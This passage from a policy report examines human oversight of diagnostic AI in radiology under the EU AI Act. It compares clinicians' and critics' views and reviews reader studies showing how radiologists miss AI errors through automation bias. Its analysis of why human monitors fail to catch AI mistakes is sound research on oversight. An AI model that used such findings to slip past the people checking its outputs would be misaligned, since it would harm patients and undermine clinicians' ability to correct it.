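A radiologist could therefore use one tool that falls under the full oversight rules and another that is exempt on the same day. The hospital cannot tell from its own purchase records which rules apply, so it needs the manufacturer to state when the model first went on sale in the EU and whether any later version involved a significant change in design.

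## Three views of what human oversight can achieve

The AI Act does not specify how many of a diagnostic AI system's errors its human overseers should catch, and doctors, lawyers and researchers disagree about how many they can catch. Medical associations want a clinician to be responsible for every diagnosis. Critics of oversight laws think a lone overseer is a weak safeguard and may mainly serve to take the blame. Others want hospitals to divide cases between software and radiologists instead of asking a person to check every output.

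### A responsible clinician for every case

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) set out the clinicians' position in a July 2026 statement on the pending reform of EU device law, which would remove medical devices from the scope of Article 26. The association argues that doctors are responsible for the whole process of deciding on a diagnosis and a treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including any suggestions from machine-learning systems. It concludes that human oversight must always be in place, because doctors cannot delegate this task, "auch nicht an eine KI" (not even to an AI).

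This argument is based on duty, and the association gives no figures on how often doctors catch software errors. Proof that software reads mammograms better than radiologists would not refute the argument, because software cannot be held responsible for a diagnosis. The statement does not specify how closely a doctor must look. A head of department who chose the software's threshold and audited its results could claim to oversee the whole process without seeing each image. But the association also insists that a person must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and only someone who has looked at the patient's case can sensibly do that.

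The European Society of Radiology (ESR) reached a similar position on more practical grounds. In *Guiding AI in radiology*, its working group on the AI Act (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the overseer should have training in the task the AI performs, so a tool that interprets images may need a radiologist to oversee it. On this view, a hospital could not satisfy the Act by appointing an IT manager who understands neural networks but cannot read a mammogram.

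One argument for this position is that a diagnosis depends on more than the image. A scar can look like a tumour, and a radiologist who knows that the patient had surgery on that breast last year will judge it differently. The same finding means something different in a woman whose doctor has felt a lump. Kotter and colleagues extend the concern to language models that seem harmless because they only polish the wording of a report, but can alter its nuance and therefore the patient's treatment. They also want triage tools, which move urgent scans up the radiologist's list, to count as high-risk, partly because such tools could favour some groups of patients over others. The argument from context is weaker for screening, where most women have no symptoms, and will become weaker wherever software gains access to the patient's full record.

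Clinicians also argue that patients need someone who answers to them. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a result, complain to the doctor's professional body and sue. If software alone cleared her scan, she might have to work out whether the hospital, the vendor or the developer was at fault. Kotter and colleagues read the Act as leaving responsibility "in the hands of the caretakers", meaning medical staff. They note that this choice gives less attention to other possibilities, such as public or industrial responsibility.

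The remaining argument is that when software fails badly on an image unlike those it was trained on, for example because the patient moved or has a rare implant, a radiologist may see at a glance that something is wrong. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of a prostate MRI tool, relies on this ability. If the image is poor or the output does not seem to fit the scan, the user should pass the case to a radiologist and record the reason.

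Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that trained staff can notice and override an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use an algorithm that scores the risk to a child, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. Green (2021) cites this result in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, although most of his article argues the other way. The result doesn't show that radiologists will notice a small tumour that the software has left unmarked, which is much harder to spot than an absurd score.

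Opponents reply that a doctor may be responsible for every diagnosis and still fail to notice when the software is wrong. Kotter and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that growing workloads could lead to automation bias, and that radiologists could lose skills they will need when the software fails or is unavailable. They call for research into the mental load at which oversight stops working, and for ways to measure the quality of oversight. They also recommend regular training and recertification. If nobody yet knows how to measure the quality of oversight, requiring a radiologist to judge every case does not guarantee that her oversight is effective.

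The ESR also concedes that individual departments cannot detect every problem. A missed lesion may turn out to be cancer only years later, and a small change in the rate of some harm may be visible only in a very large dataset. Kotter and colleagues therefore argue that users should not have to do the monitoring alone. The society followed up in December 2025 with separate recommendations, *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025). Its position thus relies less on the individual than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests, although it still wants a trained specialist to oversee the interpretation of images.

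### The overseer as a weak safeguard

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge's decision on whether to follow a risk score. He sorted the documents by what that person is supposed to do, and found a weakness in each approach.

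| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions by "solely" automated means | 20 | A token human check is enough to comply |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and training does not eliminate automation bias |

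The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and other documents try to prevent superficial oversight, but Green doubts that they succeed. Two groups that had the authority to disagree with an algorithm used that authority poorly. Police officers in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detained more people.

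Green traces the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does at least part of it better than people. It then asks those people to check the machine, and judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. If a radiologist misses a faint tumour when she reads a scan alone, she is poorly placed to notice that the software has missed it too.

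It is also hard to say what oversight is for, as *State v. Loomis* shows. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and is useless if it may never change one. A hospital likewise buys a mammography tool to change some of its radiologists' verdicts, so telling them to use their own judgment does not help them decide which changes to accept.

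Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules can do harm. They give the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a poor algorithm, and they shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial match, the vendors and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

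In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator in such cases to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that was losing water, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored trouble with a clogged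 filter for weeks.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, describes a situation closer to the AI Act's. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If they fail together and the autopilot has met its standard, only the pilot is left to blame. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its accuracy requirement covers only the software.

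Elish does not claim that operators of automated systems always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. In medical imaging, a missed cancer also comes to light slowly, which gives investigators time to look at the software. But the radiologist is an obvious person to blame because, unlike the technicians, she had the evidence in front of her, and a tumour is often easy to see on an old image once everyone knows where it is.

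Her analysis is a limited guide to the law because she studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer in recent decades, so a system can save lives even when blame is assigned unfairly.

### Whether a court could prove automation bias

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act assigns the problem to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties responsible. Article 14 is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but the Act mentions automation bias only among the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer controls the display and the instructions, while the hospital controls the workload, the training and the working environment, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore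 interpret the hospital's duty to provide competent and supported overseers as including a duty to make them aware of the bias.

They also fear that manufacturers will try to make overseers aware of the bias just by adding a paragraph to the manual. They think this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If they are right, a regulator would have to show that the overseers were in fact unaware of the bias, or that the measures had failed to reduce it.

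Courts already establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, so proving automation bias is possible in principle. But a single decision will rarely show that a person was biased, and psychologists normally detect automation bias by experiment. Re-enacting a hospital's working conditions for a trial would take a lot of time and money. Standardised tests might one day help, although Laux and Ruschemeier point out that researchers still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

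A made-up example shows how hard it can be to prove that automation bias harmed a particular patient. Suppose that radiologists miss 20% of a certain type of cancer when they read alone, and 30% when the software has wrongly tagged the image "normal". If the tag never helps anyone find a tumour, it causes one in three of the misses that occur under it. The odds are therefore two to one that a radiologist who missed a patient's cancer under the tag would have missed it anyway. Although the bias is substantial, a court that asked whether it probably caused this patient's harm would have to answer no.

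Statistics from many patients could reveal the pattern, but not quickly. By the usual standards, a study would need about 290 cancers in each group to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%. Screening at the 12 German sites described earlier found only 45 cancers among examinations tagged "normal". A single hospital is unlikely to collect enough cases to prove whether its own radiologists are biased.

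Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now. An expert could review what the hospital told its overseers about automation bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. But time stamps are ambiguous, as the German reading times showed.

Proving bias also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects job applicants, where the developer, the employer and a court may all define fairness differently. The right answer is easier to establish in radiology, because a biopsy can usually show whether a recalled woman has cancer. For women who are not recalled, this becomes clear only years later, if ever.

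They also warn that, because the Act names no bias other than over-reliance, a manufacturer that wants to protect itself could design a display that encourages radiologists to reject the software's advice, including advice that is correct. In this report's terms, the display would replace automation bias with automation neglect, and patients would be harmed when radiologists missed cancers as a result. The lawyers suspect that the Act's one-sided wording reflects a preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error.

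### What the critics would do instead, and the clinicians' reply

None of these critics wants to remove people from the process altogether. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which shifts the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use an algorithm. The organisation must first justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If it relies on a human overseer, it must show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan, and monitoring continues after adoption. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for human oversight to refer to current research on automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for the bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too expensive to require everywhere.

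A hospital could adopt part of this without waiting for a law. Before switching on a mammography tool, it could give its radiologists a set of past cases, including some that the software gets wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch. The results would be better evidence of how well its oversight works than a signed statement that everyone has read the manual.

Clinicians can object that most of the critics' evidence comes from other fields. A judge cannot see whether a defendant will commit another crime, so she has little independent evidence to check a risk score against. A radiologist sees the same image as the software and has trained for years to interpret it. She also learns the results of biopsies, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what he would have done if released. These differences are a reason to test radiologists separately, but not to assume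 that they will do better, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator made errors with the automated aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

Another reply is that a weak safeguard may still be worth having. A radiologist who catches a third of the cancers the software misses has helped those patients. The unfairness Elish describes could call for better liability rules rather than fewer radiologists. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way, but she objects that the blame so often falls only on the operator and not on the designers and managers.

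### Dividing the work between software and readers

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the cardiologist Eric Topol draw a different lesson from the same failures. In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they proposed "role separation", in which software and radiologists do different parts of the work instead of examining the same image together. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that they start from recent evidence that assistive AI does not always improve diagnosis. Some of that evidence comes from Rajpurkar's experiments with Agarwal and others.

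Their explanation is that radiologists assisted by AI "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," as Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In a passage included in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, the editorial argues that merging the radiologist's and the AI's work into one process can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. Rajpurkar does not favour full automation either. The editorial describes three ways to divide the work.

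| Model | What the software does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records | Interprets the image |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up afterwards | Interprets the image before the software contributes |
| Case allocation | Handles some cases alone | Handles other cases alone, and shares the rest with the software |

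The models differ in how much human oversight they give up. In the first two, a radiologist still interprets every image. Both models reduce the opportunities for automation bias but do not remove them all, because a radiologist can trust a wrong summary of the patient's history or overlook a mistake in a drafted report. Only case allocation can leave an image without a human reader. Hospitals could also combine the models. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that lets AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and has doctors go first when they are teaching trainees.

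The German screening data show the trade-off in case allocation. If the sites had let the software clear every examination it tagged "normal", they would have spared 3,022 women without cancer a recall and given their radiologists 262,055 fewer examinations to read. They would also have missed 45 cancers, less than 2% of those that screening found. Anyone who prefers human reading on these figures must regard a missed cancer as at least 67 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, before counting the radiologists' time. Many patients and doctors would, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a recall usually ends in reassurance. But the radiologists could spend the time they saved on harder images.

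Green's framework partly supports this approach. He would let software make most decisions if it has proved trustworthy and the decisions need little human discretion. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. Identifying clearly normal mammograms might meet both conditions, but deciding whether to operate on a frail patient would need too much discretion, because it involves weighing that patient's wishes and circumstances.

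Role separation still involves supervising the software. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and to publish the results. They also suggest a new form of clinical certification, possibly from independent bodies, that would cover how a tool fits into real workflows. The prostate MRI case study takes a similar approach under the AI Act. Its tool rules out disease only through a conservative pathway that sends uncertain cases to a person, and the hospital must monitor the tool more strictly because it is partly autonomous.

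Supervising the whole system is harder than it sounds, though. If software cleared 100,000 mammograms and radiologists re-read a random 5% of them, they would find fewer than one cancer on average at the German rate of about one in 5,800. If the software became twice as likely to miss a cancer, they would still find fewer than two. That difference is too small to detect with a spot check of this size. The programme would have to link its records to later cancer diagnoses, and it would learn of a problem only after some women had become ill.

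Defenders of the clinician's role have other objections. The Bundesärztekammer holds that software that clears a patient without a doctor would perform the task that doctors may not delegate. *Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors. One of its concerns is that experts defer to AI even when their first judgment was right, but this is also a reason to have experts and AI work separately. Rajpurkar himself said in 2025 that AI was "not there yet", though he was referring to general systems that could do the range of tasks a senior trainee handles. Case allocation in screening requires only a system that recognises normal mammograms very reliably.

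Some authors think EU law already rules out autonomous reading. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review focused on Romania, argues that the AI Act does not accept autonomous medical AI and requires close and permanent human supervision. This claim goes further than the text of the Act, which does not require a person to examine every image.

### The limit in radiation protection law

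The EU's radiation protection directive, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2014), poses a clearer obstacle and predates the current debate. Article 57, in *Chapter VII Medical Exposures*, requires member states to ensure that any medical exposure to radiation takes place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. Article 4 defines clinical responsibility as covering individual exposures and including "clinical evaluation of the outcome". For a mammogram, that outcome is presumably the image.

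The Directive covers X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and nuclear medicine, all of which use ionising radiation, but not MRI or ultrasound. It applies to people without symptoms as well as to patients, so it includes breast screening. A hospital that let software clear mammograms would therefore face this obstacle, but one that let software clear prostate MRI scans would not.

The extent of the obstacle depends on what it means to be responsible for an evaluation. On a strict reading, a practitioner must evaluate each image personally. The Directive supports this reading by separating clinical responsibility from the "practical aspects" of a procedure, which other people may carry out. The definition of practical aspects includes operating the equipment and processing images but does not mention evaluating the result. Image processing easily covers software that sharpens a mammogram, but not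 software that classifies it as free of cancer.

On a looser reading, the practitioner must ensure that a proper evaluation takes place and answer for it, but may rely on validated software to do it. The definition refers to responsibility for the evaluation and does not explicitly require the practitioner to carry it out alone. A radiologist who approved the software, set its threshold and remained answerable for every result might satisfy the Directive. This reading allows case allocation, but it also makes one person responsible for thousands of images she has never seen, which is close to the position Elish warns about.

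The Directive's text does not settle the matter, and member states implement it through their own laws, which may be stricter. Spanish researchers ran a trial in which no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, but permission for a trial does not show that a routine service would be lawful. HERCA, the association of Europe's radiation protection authorities, has published a report on AI in healthcare to guide its members' work.

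The Directive also allows a wider range of professionals to be responsible than the Bundesärztekammer does. A practitioner can be a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to take clinical responsibility. A country could therefore give the role to specially trained radiographers, but not to software.

### The facts on which the three views depend

Some of this dispute is about values. Experiments can't determine whether a patient is entitled to a human judgment, or how many unnecessary recalls are worth one earlier diagnosis. But each view also depends on assumptions about what happens in reading rooms, and researchers can test those.

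The most basic question is whether readers catch the software's errors. The clinicians' argument about unusual failures depends on readers catching at least the conspicuous ones. Green expects readers to catch too few. The type of error they catch matters as much as the total. If radiologists reliably reject false marks but overlook unmarked tumours, a human check will protect patients from unnecessary recalls much better than from missed cancers.

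Even readers who catch many errors can do harm if they also overturn correct outputs. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reader corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reader wrongly overturns. Compared with the software alone, the reader changes the number of correct results per case by

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, and the reader corrects half of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct outputs. She corrects 100 errors and introduces 98, so the total barely changes. If better software halves the error rate and she behaves as before, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 99. Oversight that was once useful can therefore become harmful as the software improves, unless the errors she corrects are much more serious than those she introduces. Trials such as MASAI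 instead compare readers with AI to readers without it. A good result shows that adding the software helped, but not that the reader improved on what the software would have done alone.

These numbers could change if hospitals reduce automation bias. If better training, a different display or a rule that radiologists record their own verdict first raised *c* without raising *w*, the clinicians' position would become much stronger and the case for separating roles weaker. Green accepts that asking people to decide before they see the output can help, but he doubts that training or design can remove the problem entirely.

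The three views all depend on whether hospitals can run the oversight the law describes. Radiologists need enough time to disagree with the software, and someone has to check the results against what later happened to patients. Letting the software clear some images on its own would save reading time but require even better follow-up, since no radiologist would have seen those images. However it divides the work, a hospital that cannot link its readings to later cancer diagnoses will not know whether its radiologists or its software are missing tumours.

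## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. These studies can measure what share of the software's errors clinicians correct, which a hospital that relies on human oversight needs to know. They can also measure whether the software makes clinicians less accurate, but only if the same images are also read without it.

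### Early evidence from older software

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's imaging AI, spread through mammography in the 2000s. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave film readers a set of mammograms with an unusually large share of cancers that CAD had failed to mark. Readers using CAD found fewer of these cancers than readers who saw the same films without it, probably because the absence of a mark reassured them.

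In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias in medicine and other fields. They found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, although such software improved decisions overall. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes later laboratory work with a similar result. Accurate marks help people find rare targets, but people miss more cancers when the marks are inaccurate.

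### Wrong verdicts

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group of radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for each group's average experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

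| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which is a poor result for oversight. The comparison is an incomplete measure of automation bias, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones and not with unaided reading. Some of the difference could therefore come from right suggestions raising scores. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have chosen the correct category half the time, right suggestions would account for about 30 points of the 60-point gap and wrong ones for the other 30.

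That assumption is plausible. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had 10 radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI. The residents chose exactly the same BI-RADS category as two experts in only 46.6% of readings. They had at most a year's experience of breast imaging and read different images from Dratsch's radiologists, so the figure is only a rough guide to how those radiologists would have done alone. It does show that the exact category is hard to choose. Choosing the wrong one does not always matter to the patient, since a woman whose mammogram is put in category 2 instead of category 1 needs no further tests either way.

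A wrong verdict can also be a number, such as an estimated risk of cancer. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases as written reports. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2024, wrote the reports and a risk estimate for each, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

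Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. For cancers, their score fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3% overall.

This experiment had no unaided group either. The researchers planted the misleading estimates, so the results do not show how often a language model would produce one. The task was also easier than reading a mammogram in one respect. The report already named findings such as an irregular mass, so residents had to know what they implied but did not have to find them.

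The residents often sensed that something was wrong with the misleading estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 4 in the sensible estimates and 2 in the misleading ones. But in 19.4% of the cases where a resident chose the correct BI-RADS group despite a misleading estimate, the resident still recommended the next step that the estimate implied.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

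When the AI fails to mark an abnormality, the reader has no claim to dispute. The most direct recent test comes from Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, which published its full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Ten readers from Britain's national screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI product, while a device tracked their eyes. Lunit outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

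The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women. It had correctly marked 26 other cancers and correctly cleared six other healthy women.

For the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a typical reader found about 10 of these cancers alone and five or six with AI. For the 14 false alarms, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of the women alone and five or six with AI.

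The radiologists corrected 39% of each kind of error the software made, missed cancers and false alarms. Using the software made them worse at finding the cancers it missed than they had been alone, but better at clearing the healthy women it wrongly flagged. They still wrongly recalled most of those women, although Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that they handled false alarms well and maintained good specificity.

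A false mark can help a reader to clear a healthy woman, and an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one reason. The software put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers marked a false finding when they read it without the software, and only two did so with it. A radiologist worried about a shadow may relax on seeing that the software marked it too but gave it a low score.

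The readers may also have recalled fewer women in the second round, which alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Since everyone read without AI first, the experiment cannot fully separate the software's effect from other changes between the rounds, such as familiarity with the images or the test.

The 32-point drop in sensitivity should not all be called bias, because it combines sensible and excessive reliance on the software, and the experiment cannot show how much is excessive. For example, a reader might see a faint density and put the chance of cancer at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If, among images like this one, the software leaves 10% of cancers and 80% of healthy breasts unmarked, the absence of a mark should cut the odds to 1 to 72, a probability of about 1.4%. A reader who then decides against recall has weighed the evidence correctly, but she will be wrong about every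 cancer in a set that the researchers selected because the software had missed it.

The Nottingham team suggests that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks, but should avoid adding marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for examinations without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. With a given algorithm, lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks, so manufacturers can achieve both aims only with a more accurate algorithm.

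### What the eye movements show

If automation bias is mainly a matter of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey theorize, readers should search unmarked areas less thoroughly. Taib and colleagues found a change in that direction. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it.

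The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane wrote in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the missed cancers, because readers looked at them less often and for less time. AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers. The researchers' abstract, however, reports the shorter fixations on the false alarms, which readers judged more accurately with AI than without it. Less looking therefore accompanied worse decisions on the missed cancers but better decisions on the false alarms.

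A radiologist can miss a tumour because her eyes never reach it, because she looks at it without recognising it, or because she recognises something suspicious but decides not to recall the woman. An average fixation rate for a whole examination cannot distinguish these causes. The remedy depends on the cause, since advice to search more carefully will not help a radiologist who saw the tumour and decided against recall.

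Hall reports that correct suggestions did not change the readers' eye movements, which is the best evidence for a real effect on attention. If the readers had just sped up in the second round, their fixations should have changed on those cases too. But the differences are small, and the experiment was small and made several comparisons, so a result such as the fixation rate (p = 0.03) could easily be due to chance.

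A 2025 experiment more firmly supports the idea that marks redirect attention. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without another commercial product, Transpara. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that with AI they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. The same shift could make them less accurate when the tumour lies in the rest of the breast, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

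### False marks on aneurysms

False marks may still do harm, even though specificity rose in the Nottingham experiment. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested their effect on readings of brain artery scans. Nine radiologists in Munich examined 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel. In each session the radiologists read half of the scans with AI and half without, whereas the Nottingham readers did all their unaided reading first.

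The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table shows how often they gave the lowest rating to the arteries that the software had wrongly marked.

| Radiologists | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Three general radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Three neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

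The false marks led the residents to recommend more follow-up examinations, for 10 of their 30 readings without AI and 22 with it. Almost all the extra examinations were MRI scans, which are safe but cost money and can worry the patient. The software also helped these residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its marks.

The groups were very small. Kim and colleagues counted each reading as a separate observation when calculating how large the experiment had to be, but 30 ratings from three residents are weaker evidence about residents in general than one rating from each of 30 residents. The radiologists were also told to look at the marks before the original images, which probably increased the marks' influence. Two of them said that in practice they would feel obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, for fear of legal trouble. Such a decision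 looks like automation bias in a hospital's statistics, even though the radiologist has noticed the error.

The test included no aneurysms that the software had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about misses. That attitude could be dangerous when the software fails to mark an aneurysm.

### When readers change their minds

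Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice shows directly whether the advice changed it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this online with 40 radiographers and 54 student radiographers. In Britain, radiographers often interpret X-rays as well as taking them. Each participant judged up to three examinations of the arm or hand. They answered unaided, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the software, and finally saw its diagnosis and how confident it was, as a percentage. The software correctly diagnosed only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool.

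When the software was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before any AI feedback to 49.4% after all of it, and radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the software was right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points and radiographers' by 14.7. Students said the software's diagnosis changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

These figures have several limitations. Many participants took the test on their phones, and random guessing would have been right half the time. Participants saw the software's diagnosis only after they had seen every image in the examination, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra views. Working alone, participants were more accurate on the examinations that the software got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%), so the two sets of images were not equally difficult.

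Cîrlig and colleagues studied whether residents changed their answers after seeing AI output that contained no planted errors. Four weeks after reading mammograms unaided, 10 residents saw the same images with a commercial product's output and their own earlier answers. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings. Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 moved further away. The residents' confidence changed more often, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57. In 325 readings only their confidence changed, and in 271 of those they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment.

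Seeing their earlier answers probably made the residents less willing to change them. No group looked at the images a second time without AI, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. The study used the experts' category as the standard rather than a biopsy result, so a resident who moved closer to the experts was not necessarily more accurate.

Other experiments give very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a rate of 33.9% in a study of breast radiologists by Pesapane and colleagues, or 61 of 180 cases in which the AI's advice came second. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted, since a rate among all consultations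 will be much lower than a rate among only those where the AI was wrong.

Clinicians do not always trust software more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first opinions from either an AI product or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Sánchez describes another experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

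### Whether missing marks or false marks do more harm

The experiments measured different things, so the figures in the last column below are not comparable across rows. It is more informative to compare each result with unaided reading, where the experiment included it.

| Experiment | What the AI got wrong | Result without AI | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category | Not measured | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |
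| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancers | 71% found | 39% found |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarms | 21% correctly cleared | 39% correctly cleared |
| Kim and colleagues | False aneurysm marks | 62% rated "certainly absent" | 44% rated "certainly absent" |
| Rainey and colleagues | Diagnosis on X-rays | 62% correct | 58% correct |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Estimated cancer risk | Not measured | 67% chose the right next step |

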